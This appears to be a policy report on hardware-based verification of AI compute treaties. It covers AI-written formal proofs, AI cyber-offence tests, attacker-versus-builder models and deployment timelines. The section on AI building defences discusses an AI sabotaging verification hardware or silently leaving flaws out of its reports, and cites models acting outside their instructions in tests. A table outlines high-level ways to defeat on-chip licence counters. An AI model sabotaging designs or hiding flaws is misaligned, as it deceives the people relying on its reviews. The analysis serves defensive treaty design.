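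Newer models have since replaced these, but *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (June 2026) found that extra training doesn't easily fix such errors. It tested nine leading proprietary models and several others on 156 small Verilog problems, again with one attempt each. Extra training on examples taught models to write code that compiled, but the code then failed tests of what the circuit did. The paper concludes that a model's limit depends mainly on what it learned in pre-training, though it predicts that agents that test and revise their work will solve some of the hardest problems.

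*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how Jason Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, directed a small group of AI agents in his evenings and weekends. In five weeks they produced a compiler, a simple operating system and a RISC-V processor, and he submitted the processor to a shared production run for small chips. Agents wrote all the Verilog that didn't come from a proved generator. The design takes up less than a quarter of a square millimetre and has 11,212 logic cells. It is probably larger than one of the security blocks in Petrie's licensing scheme, but it is tiny compared with an AI chip.

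Proofs covered only part of this processor. In the first version he submitted, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells, or 32%, came from circuits that the proof assistant Lean had checked. Agents wrote the rest as ordinary Verilog. He had not worked out the share for the larger final version. He collected these figures himself in August, before the production run was due to close, so they describe a design, not a working chip.

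Checking such a design takes several steps, because software can introduce a mistake each time it translates the design. Lean couldn't read ordinary Verilog, so Hickey's agents used another tool to confirm that each version of the circuit did the same thing as the one before. Three agents built the three checkers in this chain. The checkers' results differed twice, and the agents had to trace the differences byte by byte.

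A proof about firmware also needs an accurate mathematical description of the processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested their description with 77 short programs, which they ran on a software emulator, a commercial RISC-V board and a simulation of an open chip design. The tests revealed 35 discrepancies, some of which were mistakes in the description. For example, the description had disks carrying out requests in the order received, but the emulated disk could reorder them.

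The same tests showed that the real board could keep running old instructions after the contents of memory had changed, which the emulator never did. xv6 lacked the instruction that clears out the old code, so a newly loaded program could have started by running code left over from a previous one. A guarantee processor with the same flaw might keep applying old rules after an update.

The xv6 project found 13 bugs in all, including ten in the kernel and one in the official mathematical model of RISC-V. One kernel bug resembles the flaw in the licence counter. A program could create so many links to a file that the kernel's count of them wrapped round to a negative number, which could crash the system. People and agents found the bugs while trying to prove the code correct, but agents can also search for flaws directly, as an attacker would.

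### The case for provable hardware

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that AI would soon make it feasible to build systems, including hardware, that provably meet requirements written by people. They called this approach the only path that guarantees controllable AGI. Part of the appeal, as with proofs about training, is that nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proofs.

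The results of 2026 support them for software. Hickey goes further and argues that proof now makes large-scale work with agents usable, because one person can't review everything that many agents write.

The main objection, which Andrew Dickson makes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is that proofs are about symbols, and nobody can describe the physical world completely enough to prove strong claims about what happens in it. This is a much bigger problem for a chip that someone can tamper with in a laboratory than for the logic of a small circuit, because engineers work hard to make circuits behave like simple mathematical objects. The table lists ways an owner might get round a licence counter and what would expose each one.

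| Attack on the licence counter | What would expose the weakness |
|---|---|
| Run the allowance below zero | A proof about the firmware |
| Overwrite the allowance from another program | A proof about the kernel |
| Exploit an error that the compiler introduced | A proof about the machine code |
| Submit the same permit twice | A proof, if the specification forbids reuse |
| Make the chip repeat an old random number, so that an old permit works again | Measurements on finished chips |
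| Jolt the power supply so that the chip skips the signature check | Laboratory attacks on finished chips |
| Have the factory add a hidden circuit | Microscope inspection of random chips |

Engineers could extend the proofs to cover some of the physical attacks. For instance, they could make the firmware check each signature twice and prove that skipping any one instruction never raises the allowance. But someone would still have to test in a laboratory whether an attacker can make the chip skip two instructions.

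*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that treaties should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspections do, rather than hardware that nobody can break. Proofs that rule out software flaws would be especially useful under that standard, because they would leave mostly physical attacks, which inspectors have the best chance of noticing. An owner who finds a software flaw can exploit it on 100,000 chips with almost no extra effort, whereas a physical attack usually means opening machines one at a time and leaves traces.

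### What people still have to do

The specification for the licence counter has at least three gaps. An owner could keep reusing the same valid permit. A counter that never goes down would satisfy the specification. *Renew* could also add so much that the number wraps round, leaving an honest owner with almost no allowance. AI agents could help find gaps like these, but governments would have to decide what they want the chips to do. For example, they might disagree about whether a company may move unused allowance from one site to another.

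Philipp found that even a careful set of proofs can miss a basic mistake. An agent writing code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote logins, put two items in the wrong order when generating encryption keys. Every proof still passed, because nobody had specified the order. The mistake appeared when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, the standard implementation.

Hickey tries to catch such mistakes earlier by writing the requirements in plain language before any code exists and having agents look for contradictions and omissions. After the proof, an agent restates the result in simpler terms, and Lean checks that the simpler statement follows from the proved one. A person still has to say what they want at the start and read the statement at the end.

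Directing the agents takes expertise. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, half of them 13 words or shorter. The long ones mostly told the agents which concepts to organise the proof around, because agents were bad at choosing these. For instance, the agents reasoned about the individual bytes on the disk until Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them define files and directories. Several times an agent spent days without making progress before they gave it a more precise goal and started again. Specialists in formal methods led the xv6 project and Hickey's, so neither shows how well a team without such specialists would do.

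Other questions require laboratory measurements. Philipp's functional proofs don't show whether the time a calculation takes reveals a secret key, so he checked this by measurement for several of the modules. Petrie's licensing scheme would get random numbers from ring oscillators, which are loops of circuitry whose timing varies slightly because of physical noise. Only measurements on real chips can show whether that noise is random enough, or whether an attacker can control it by heating the chip. Petrie and Aarne have estimated how much extra computing the encryption in a guarantee processor would need, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the effect on the AI chip's speed as an open question.

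None of these projects built or attacked governance hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich worked on a kernel, Philipp on signature code and Hickey on a small processor, all of which resemble parts of that hardware. None of them worked on anything close to a sealed enclosure.

Proofs could make it easier for rivals to accept each other's designs. Checking the whole xv6 proof takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, so each government could do it on its own computers. Governments could also use different proof assistants. The xv6 proof was originally for one called Rocq, and when Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to convert it to Lean, the new version was half as long and ran about five times faster. The conversion also exposed a bug in the software that translates the RISC-V model into Lean. In the flexHEG design that Petrie and colleagues describe, owners could also compile the firmware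 themselves from open source code to confirm that it matches the version both sides had checked.

Each side's experts would still have to read the theorem's statement. For xv6, that means about 4,600 lines of definitions and 21,000 lines describing the processor, out of 1.6 million lines in total. At 30 lines an hour, a tenth of the speed assumed earlier for inspectors reading code, ten experts would need about two weeks. The random tests of finished chips that Aarne and Petrie propose would then have to show whether the description matches the processor the factory makes.

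## Whether AI helps attackers as much as builders

An AI agent that searches a chip's firmware for flaws before the chip goes on sale could run the same search for a government that wants to cheat. This suggests an argument against counting on AI to improve verification:

1. AI that can find and fix flaws can also find and exploit them.
2. Evaders will have AI about as good as the builders' AI.
3. AI therefore helps both sides equally, and verification gains nothing.

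Claims 1 and 2 are mostly true, but claim 3 doesn't follow from them. Two sides with identical AI can gain very different amounts from it, depending on who searches for flaws first, whether anyone can repair a flaw, and how many chips it exposes.

### Break-ins by AI in 2026

*A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that developers benefit when AI finds weaknesses in their software, but that malicious users can exploit the same weaknesses faster and more widely. It credits Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with finding thousands of serious vulnerabilities. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, mentions similar systems from OpenAI and China's 360 Digital Security Group, and expects the ability to spread.

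Much of the evidence on AI's hacking ability comes from AI developers, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

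The attacks were cheap. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

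AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A configuration error also let the models start with more access than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's NCSC, which helped review the range, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

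An AI chip's small security processor has much less code to attack than an office network, and an owner trying to break into it can't expect to find a careless employee's password there. But besides trying known weaknesses, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which is roughly what an attacker would have to do with an unfamiliar chip.

Defenders can use the same skills. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes using AI to strengthen systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. Strengthening systems matters most for governance chips, because the owner controls the site and would be happy to let an intrusion go unnoticed.

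### What AI the evaders would have

Even a government with no AI industry could get strong models by downloading open-weight ones. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra in 2027. Anyone who downloads such a model can also try to remove its safeguards.

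In a treaty between the United States and China, the cheating side might even have better AI than the verifier. For example, the US government could give its engineers unreleased models that Chinese inspectors had never seen. Claim 2 is therefore a reasonable planning assumption, though it is sometimes too favorable to the verifier.

It also leaves out time. Suppose a builder checks a chip with the best model available on the day the design is final, and open models catch up after six months. If the chip stays in service for five years, an evader who waits those six months will have four and a half years to attack it with freely available models at least as good as the one that checked it. A lead of a few months is useful for firmware that the builder can update, but it does little for circuits that nobody can change.

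### From 1,000 people to 100,000 AIs

Nevo and colleagues define the most serious threat to a data centre as an operation by about 1,000 people who spend years and up to $1 billion on it. Very few organisations can do this today. In an appendix on whether highly capable AI would defeat verification, Scher and Thiergart start from this definition and suggest that once AI matches human experts, a state's top operation might look more like 100,000 AIs, each about as good as an expert or better.

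The figure of 100,000 agents is a guess, but the Zero Energy prices make it look affordable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, $1 billion would run 100,000 agents for about 38 days, which is as many hours as 1,000 people would work in 46 years. An hour of an agent's work may be worth less than an hour of a top expert's, and more hours may not help if the agents lack a necessary skill. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on a network that its successors always beat.

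Scher and Thiergart think many current proposals would probably fail against attackers with advanced AI, because the proposals were designed for a world without it. They see some hope that AI could strengthen mechanisms that can change over time, but on-chip mechanisms are harder to strengthen because the hardware is slow to replace. They also warn that superintelligent AI might find new ways to make advanced chips, which would bypass the monitoring of existing fabs.

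The argument's strength differs between the two levels of AI it covers. Nobody can say which defences would hold against a superintelligent opponent. If the opponent has 100,000 expert-level agents, the verifier can use 100,000 of its own, so the outcome depends on what each side can do with them.

### Why equal AI can produce unequal gains

Suppose some firmware has ten flaws that would let an owner cheat. The builder finds each flaw with probability b before release and fixes those it finds. The evader then searches and finds each remaining flaw with probability a. If the searches are independent, the evader's chance of finding at least one is:

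1 − (1 − a(1 − b))¹⁰

| Builder finds each flaw | Evader finds each remaining flaw | Evader finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 10% of the time | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 9% |
| 90% | 99% | 65% |

Equal improvement helps the evader when both sides go from 10% to 50%, but it helps the builder when both go from 50% to 99%, because the builder then leaves almost nothing to find. Equal progress can therefore make verification less secure for a while and more secure later. In the last row, waiting for a better model raises the evader's chance from 61% to 65%, even though the builder did nothing wrong.

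The searches would not really be independent, because two sides using similar models would tend to find the same flaws. This helps the builder, which looks first. Nobody knows where today's models fall in this table for chip firmware. The figure of ten flaws is also arbitrary, and a large old program might have hundreds. Reducing the amount of code that has to be secure therefore helps as much as a better search.

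A proof does better than any search because it guarantees that the system has none of the flaws the specification rules out. Improvements in the evader's AI can't change that, although the AI can still look for flaws outside the specification.

The verifier also has the advantage of needing only to detect cheating, not prevent it. An intruder stealing a file needs to succeed once, but someone hiding a training run must evade every check until the run is over. Under the assumptions in the earlier table of hidden clusters, 100,000 H100s would need six months to do 10²⁷ FLOP. If the verifier had a 1% chance of detecting the run on any given day, it would have an 84% chance of detecting it within 180 days.

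The evader's main advantage is that it owns the chips. It can take them apart in a private laboratory, try an attack thousands of times and wait to use it until it works. The verifier never sees the failed attempts, whereas a company defending its network can log an attacker's failures. The evader can also sacrifice some chips to learn how they fail, and it needs only one flaw that it can exploit on all the others.

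### Limiting what one flaw is worth

The cost of cheating with N chips is roughly:

cost = F + N × c

F is the cost of finding a way to break one chip, and c is the cost of using it on each further chip. AI mainly lowers F, because finding a flaw takes skilled thought and many attempts. Designers should therefore try to keep c high.

If a flaw works through software alone, c, the cost of exploiting it on each chip, is close to zero. Finding such a flaw for $1 billion and using it on 10,000 chips would cost $100,000 per chip. If AI cut the cost of the search to $10 million, that would fall to $1,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H100's price. But if each chip needed $20,000 of laboratory work, the total would stay above $200 million however cheap the search became.

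Giving each chip its own secret key is the simplest way to raise c. If every chip signed its reports with the same key, an evader who extracted it once could use an ordinary computer to impersonate any chip in the world. With separate keys, extracting the key from one chip lets the evader impersonate only that chip. The verifier can also watch for a key being used in two places at once and reject its signatures from then on.

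If a technician needed a week to extract the key from each chip, extracting 10,000 keys would take about 200 person-years. AI can plan the attack and write the instructions, but until robots can do delicate laboratory work, a person has to open each enclosure. Enclosures that destroy the chip when they detect tampering also make failed attempts visible. If half the attempts set off the sensors, an evader would need to open 20,000 chips to get 10,000 keys, and would have 10,000 dead chips to explain. At the failure rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a site with 100,000 chips should lose about 450 a year.

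Giving each chip its own key doesn't help when the flaw is in the code that uses the key. If an attacker can make the firmware sign a false report, the same attack works on every chip running that firmware. The manufacturer's signing key is also a single secret, which is a good reason to require several signatures for an update.

The six layers that Baker and colleagues describe also offer protection, since breaking one need not defeat the others. If each layer independently misses a given violation half the time, all six miss it only 1.6% of the time. But an AI that can break into one monitoring device may be able to break into the others, since the chip's logs, network taps and sensors all depend on computers. If those three failed together, only whistleblowers, interviews and spies would remain, and the chance that they all miss the violation would be 12.5%. Having different teams build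 the three technical layers with different hardware and code would make it harder for one attack to defeat all three.

### When an AI builds the defences

An AI that designs secure hardware could also plant a flaw in it or fail to report one. Scher and Thiergart warn that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers intended, might sabotage the verification system it was supposed to protect. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted outside their instructions during AISI tests in 2026 by attacking "real people and organizations".

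A flaw that an AI plants in a design is easier to guard against than one it deliberately leaves out of a report, because a proof checker or another reviewer may catch the planted flaw in the design. The omission leaves nothing to inspect and looks the same as an honest mistake.

Engineers can test for this by hiding known flaws in the code and counting how many the AI reports. An AI that recognised the test could pass it and still stay silent about the real flaws, so it also helps to compare reviewers. If one reviewer finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is:

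total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose an American model finds 40 flaws and a Chinese model finds 30, with 24 in common. That overlap gives an estimated total of 50 flaws. The models found 46 between them, so about four probably remain. If the models share blind spots because they learned from similar data, more than four remain. Two models from rival countries are at least less likely to have the same hidden goals.

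Rivals have their own reasons to distrust a design made by AI. A Chinese engineer who receives a guarantee processor designed by an American model has to worry about what the American government asked for and about what the model did without being asked. China could run its own models over the published design and recheck any proofs, but it would still need to know that the factory built that design. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, in which the task is to check that a scan of a finished chip matches the text that describes its circuits. AI might be very useful for that, and each side could write its own checker.

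During joint review, however, a government that finds a flaw in the shared design may be tempted to keep it secret so it can cheat later. To discourage this, each side could give the other a hash of its list of flaws before either sees the other's list, so that neither could later change its list undetected. A government could still leave a flaw off, but it would gain nothing if the other side had listed it. As both sides' AI improves and they find more of the same flaws, hiding one becomes less likely to work.

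IFP proposes an "adversarial grand challenge" in which each team would get a real cluster of AI chips drawing less than about 1 MW and sign mock agreements with the others. The organisers would pay prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, and for proving that another team had broken one. IFP argues that verification developers, like software developers, will have to keep improving their defences as people find new ways around them. The contest would also give a better idea of how much AI helps each side than any estimate made in advance.

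### Firmware

AI should help builders more than evaders with new firmware if the firmware is small, builders can prove its main properties, and owners have to install updates. Permits that expire make updates hard to avoid, because the verifier can refuse to renew them for chips that aren't running the latest version.

Approving updates could take too long. Britain's NCSC tells organisations to repair vulnerabilities within hours, but a treaty might require several governments to sign off on each repair. If approval took two and a half weeks, 10,000 H100s could do 10²⁵ FLOP in the meantime. Negotiators would need to create a faster procedure for emergencies or agree that chips with a known serious flaw stay off until the repair is ready.

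The firmware on chips already in use favours evaders, because only the manufacturer can fix it and someone with smuggled chips has no reason to install the fix. Haigh advises companies to replace or take offline any internet-facing systems they can't scan, patch or monitor. A treaty could treat old chips the same way, with inspectors confirming that they are off.

### Silicon

Over the life of a chip, evaders probably gain more from AI than builders do, because models keep improving while the chip's circuits stay the same. Builders can reduce this risk by putting as little as possible in fixed circuits and the rest in updatable firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes this for the rules the chip enforces. The parts that must stay fixed, such as the circuit that checks the first signature when the chip starts, may be small enough to prove correct.

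AI that analyzes scans of randomly chosen finished chips would help builders more than evaders, because an evader who has altered chips at the factory must hide the change from every inspection method invented later.

### Physical enclosures

AI makes the least difference to physical tampering. Attackers and builders can only learn how an enclosure responds to a drill or a chemical by testing it, which takes laboratories and time. AI may suggest new attacks and better sensors, but nobody has published a measurement of how much it helps with either.

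Attackers may therefore focus mainly on enclosures. The RUSI commentary predicts that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding vulnerabilities, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, operations that combine hacking with physical access, and insiders. An evader that can't get through a proven licensing program would try to break into the enclosure instead. Funders of governance hardware should spend at least as much on attacking prototypes in a laboratory as on improving code.

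### Cryptography

Cryptography still favours builders, though less certainly than a year ago. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged an immediate upgrade of encryption after private warnings from AI companies (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Two days earlier, Anthropic had said it had found a method that quantum computers could use even against post-quantum encryption, which is meant to resist them (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

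The results concern structured lattices, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and lattice-based encryption relies on the difficulty of finding particular points in it. Structured lattices have extra patterns that make the keys smaller but might also help an attacker. Anthropic said the findings had no practical consequences for today's security systems, and the NSA and two other US bodies said jointly that recent AI advances pose no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA still recommends moving to post-quantum methods, because quantum computers would break many of the older ones.

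A chip sold in 2027 may have to rely on its signature scheme until the 2030s. Designers can hedge by requiring two signatures based on different mathematical problems, so an evader has to break both. For the fixed circuit that checks the first signature, they can use a hash-based scheme such as LMS, which doesn't use lattices. Its security depends on how hard it is to find an input that produces a given hash.

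A future break in the cryptography would do more harm to secrecy than to verification. A forged signature is useful only while somebody still relies on the signing key, and the verifier can replace most keys. But a spy can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it in ten years, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. An AI developer might therefore refuse to let even encrypted model weights leave the building.

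### Human inspection

AI helps an evader more with evidence that reaches inspectors indirectly than with what they check themselves. It can forge invoices, keep thousands of false log entries consistent and prepare staff for interviews. Its arguments can't mislead an inspector who is counting chips or checking that a building's power is off. Inspectors can use AI to look for contradictions, but they should give more weight to what they measure themselves.

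AI also reduces the number of people who need to know about a secret project. In the earlier example, a project known to 200 people had an 87% chance of at least one report in a year. If AI agents did the research and only ten people knew, the chance would fall to about 10%. The evader would still need people to install the chips, connect the power and repair the cooling. Whistleblower programmes could therefore do more to reach electricians and technicians, and rely less on researchers.

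## How much time AI saves, and what waiting for it costs

AI agents can cut the human labour in some verification work to a tenth or less, but a finished system also depends on factories, laboratories and the owners of old chips. Training methods keep improving and companies keep shipping new chips, so a government that waits for better AI will face a harder job when it starts.

### Published build times

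Most of the published estimates come from Scher and Thiergart. Their figures cover both designing a mechanism and putting it into service.

| Job | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Limit the network links between groups of chips | 1–2 years |
| Add operating licences to existing chips through firmware | 1–3 years |
| Add a secure processor and sealed enclosure to existing servers | 1–3 years |
| Build a data centre that both sides trust to rerun work | 1–6 years |
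| Make chips with stronger security and get them into most of the world's stock | 2–5 years |
| Block training operations, such as the backward pass, in the chips' software | 2–15 years, if it is possible at all |

Scher and Thiergart count time from when governments commit themselves, which has not happened yet. They assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and call their assumptions "very optimistic". With money and permission already secured, technical research accounts for most of the time. They have low confidence in most of their figures.

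They rate the secure processor as a problem that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve in a year, or up to 200 person-years of work for one mechanism. IFP estimates that only about 50 people work on technical verification. Even if all of them worked on this and divided the labour perfectly, they would need up to four years.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think states could verify rules on data-centre AI "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. Their comparison of possible agreements lists such rules as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious work. They deliberately assume a hard case, in which developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss and a treaty has to cover military secrets. But like Scher and Thiergart, they are optimistic about how hard governments would try.

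Estimates for new chips differ more. Petrie and Aarne estimate that replacing older chips in frontier AI development would take four to eight years, while the top of Scher and Thiergart's range is five years.

More recent accounts describe pilots but give no date for a finished system. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines network taps with reruns of declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo builds these systems, so it has an interest in the field's growth. Amodo also describes a testbed run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes both failures and successes.

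*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop where about 40 people mostly agreed on what to build first: devices that fit into existing data centres, plus a small checking cluster that can send out very little information. Engineers can build small demonstrations from off-the-shelf parts. The report names talent, funding and coordination as the main shortages, and AI agents could ease the talent shortage.

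### The critical path of a new chip

A project's critical path is the chain of steps that must happen in sequence, which sets the project's minimum length. Speeding up other steps doesn't make the project finish sooner. The table shows an illustrative critical path for a new secure chip. The durations are assumptions and total 48 months, which is within Scher and Thiergart's range.

| Step | What happens | Months | Months that AI could speed up | Months after a tenfold speed-up |
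|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Governments and engineers agree what the chip must record or block | 4 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Design | Engineers write the circuits and firmware and lay out the chip | 9 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Checking | Engineers simulate, prove and attack the design | 6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Fabrication | A fab makes the first chips | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Testing | Laboratories measure the chips and try to break into them | 4 | 1 | 3.1 |
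| Mass production | Fabs and packaging plants make the chip in volume | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Replacement | New chips take over from old ones | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | | 48 | 18 | 31.8 |

If T is the original time, p the share of it that AI speeds up and s the speed-up, the new time is:

T′ = T[(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is 18/48, or 0.375, so Amdahl's law gives 48 × (0.625 + 0.0375) = 31.8 months for a tenfold speed-up. Even if design took no time, 30 months would remain. A threefold speed-up saves 12 months, and any further speed-up can save at most six more.

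AI could also shorten the other 30 months. If tests on the first chips reveal a flaw in the circuits, the fab has to make another batch and the laboratories have to test again, which adds nine months in this example. If AI checking cut the chance of needing another batch from 50% to 10%, it would save another 3.6 months on average.

How quickly secure chips replace older ones depends on how fast the industry grows. If the world's AI computing power triples every year and every new chip has the security features, new chips will provide 72% of that power after 14 months and 90% after about 25 months. If shipments stopped growing, the share after 14 months would be only about 56%. A treaty that capped chip production would therefore slow the spread of the chips meant to enforce it.

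Governments could also skip the replacement step by switching off old chips until new ones arrive. That would save 14 months, almost as much as the tenfold speed-up, and doing both would shorten the project to about 18 months. But leaving 20 million H100-equivalents idle would waste about $100 billion a year, assuming H100 prices and a five-year life.

### Projects that need less hardware

AI saves a much larger share of the time when nobody has to make a chip. Suppose a program that matches chips' serial numbers against customs forms and invoices takes 12 months, with ten for writing and testing the code and two for getting the records. If AI makes the code work ten times faster, the formula gives 12 × (0.167 + 0.083) = 3 months.

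A device for existing servers falls in between. In the table, it takes an assumed 24 months, including nine months of design and checking that AI could speed up. The other 15 months are for production, installation and enclosure testing.

| Project | No speed-up | Threefold | Tenfold | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chip | 48 months | 36 | 31.8 | 30 |
| Device added to existing servers | 24 months | 18 | 15.9 | 15 |
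| Software only | 12 months | 5.3 | 3 | 2 |

A tenfold reduction in human labour is plausible for code and proofs, since the xv6 kernel proof took at most about a fifteenth of the human labour per line of an earlier one. Calendar time may fall by less, because an agent that replaces ten engineers may still have to wait a week for a test to finish.

Retrofits could also take much longer to produce than software. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought the world had a few million high-performance AI chips, and that making enough sensors for them could take many months or a couple of years. The number of chips to cover has grown a lot since then.

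### How fast the compute requirement falls

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, the time it takes to drop from 100,000 chips to 10,000 is:

years = log 10 / log r

At threefold a year this takes about 2.1 years, and at sixfold about 1.3. Satellites can't reliably find a hidden site smaller than roughly 10,000 H100s.

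Ho and colleagues (2024) studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that developers could match an earlier model's performance with half the compute after about 8.4 months, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 months to 14.3, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At that rate, the compute needed falls 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

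The table shows how many chips a cheat would need by the time the illustrative secure chip was in place, starting from 100,000 today.

| Fall in compute needed each year | Time to reach 10,000 chips | Chips needed after 32 months (with AI help) | Chips needed after 48 months (without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 16,000 | 6,300 |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 5,300 | 1,200 |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 840 | 77 |
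| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 2 | Less than 1 |

The last row is a reason not to project the highest estimate over several years. At the middle rates, even if AI did the design work, a cheater could train the model on a hard-to-find cluster long before secure chips had replaced most of the old ones.

The rate might also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a published estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over a decade with its own measurements on very small runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain could be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware over the same time. Treaty limits are at least 100 million times higher than 10¹⁶ FLOP, so we can't use this result to estimate the gain for a run on 10,000 chips. But given the result, it is risky to assume that a method helps smaller runs as much as huge ones.

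Progress can also come in jumps. In the same measurements, 72% of the gain at 2023 compute levels, on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. After another change like that, a compute limit that had looked safe for years could soon be too high.

Estimates of progress also depend on how researchers measure it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models on a common scale of ability and estimated that, with the same training compute, they improved by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4.

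Better hardware also makes hidden sites smaller. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year in the work a chip does per watt. With a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, the power needed for a given capability falls 4.8-fold a year, so a capability that needs 100 MW now would need 10 MW in about a year and a half. The hardware gain helps only a cheat who can still get new chips.

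Scher and Thiergart also write that better algorithms help those with the most compute too, so the largest clusters may continue to produce the most capable models. If a treaty is meant to cover only the leading developers, watching the largest clusters may be enough. It may not be enough if the treaty is meant to keep AI below a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help make a weapon, because progressively smaller clusters can reach that level each year.

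Algorithmic progress could speed up before advanced AI arrives, because it comes mostly from research and engineering, which Scher and Thiergart expect AI to automate relatively early. An AI good enough to design secure chips quickly would probably also be good at finding ways to train models with less compute. The evidence for a speed-up so far is mixed. Anthropic's measurements suggest that capabilities began improving faster with its Mythos models, but IFP reports that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no speed-up as of August 2026.

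### Chips and models that escape in the meantime

Koopmanschap and Barten start from a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. If that stock tripled in a year, the industry would add about 40 million. If just 1% of the new chips went missing, that would be 400,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 40 hidden clusters of 10,000 each. Tracking chips from the factory would prevent most of this, and governments don't have to wait for AI to do it.

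Barnett, who works at MIRI, sorts the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how easily they could recover. He thinks they could recover from broken monitoring equipment by replacing it or switching chips off instead. Recovering would be difficult if they lost track of chips, and almost impossible once algorithms had been published or a dangerous model existed.

The model is the hardest to deal with because nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy. Barnett notes that the leading open models take up about 1 TB. That would fit in the memory of about 13 H100s, whereas training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. If inspections began after someone had trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to watch small clusters running it, as well as large clusters that might train another. Most of the methods in development are for monitoring large clusters,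 which is easier.

### Starting now or waiting for better tools

Suppose a project contains A months of work that AI can speed up. Today's tools give a speed-up of s₁, and tools that arrive in w months will give s₂. Waiting finishes the project sooner only if:

w < A(1/s₁ − 1/s₂)

For the new chip, A is 18 months. If today's tools already triple the speed, the right-hand side can't exceed six months, however good the later tools are. A team that starts now can also switch to the better tools when they arrive, so waiting is worthwhile only if it has some benefit besides speed.

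Waiting a year for better AI verification tools might leave fewer permanent flaws in a design's fixed circuits. ARIA, the British agency behind the flexHEG reports, argues that AI agents can write software far faster than anyone can check it, and funds work to make AI-assisted formal verification much faster and broader. However, keeping the fixed circuits small brings part of the same benefit without the wait.

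Waiting might also avoid building the wrong thing. Amodo says some tools can check several kinds of rule while others suit only one claim, and asks governments and companies which claims matter most. A device that proves a cluster is only running finished models would help little if the eventual treaty restricted what those models do. This is a good reason to delay single-purpose tools, but a weak reason to delay enclosures, network taps or secure processors, which many agreements could use.

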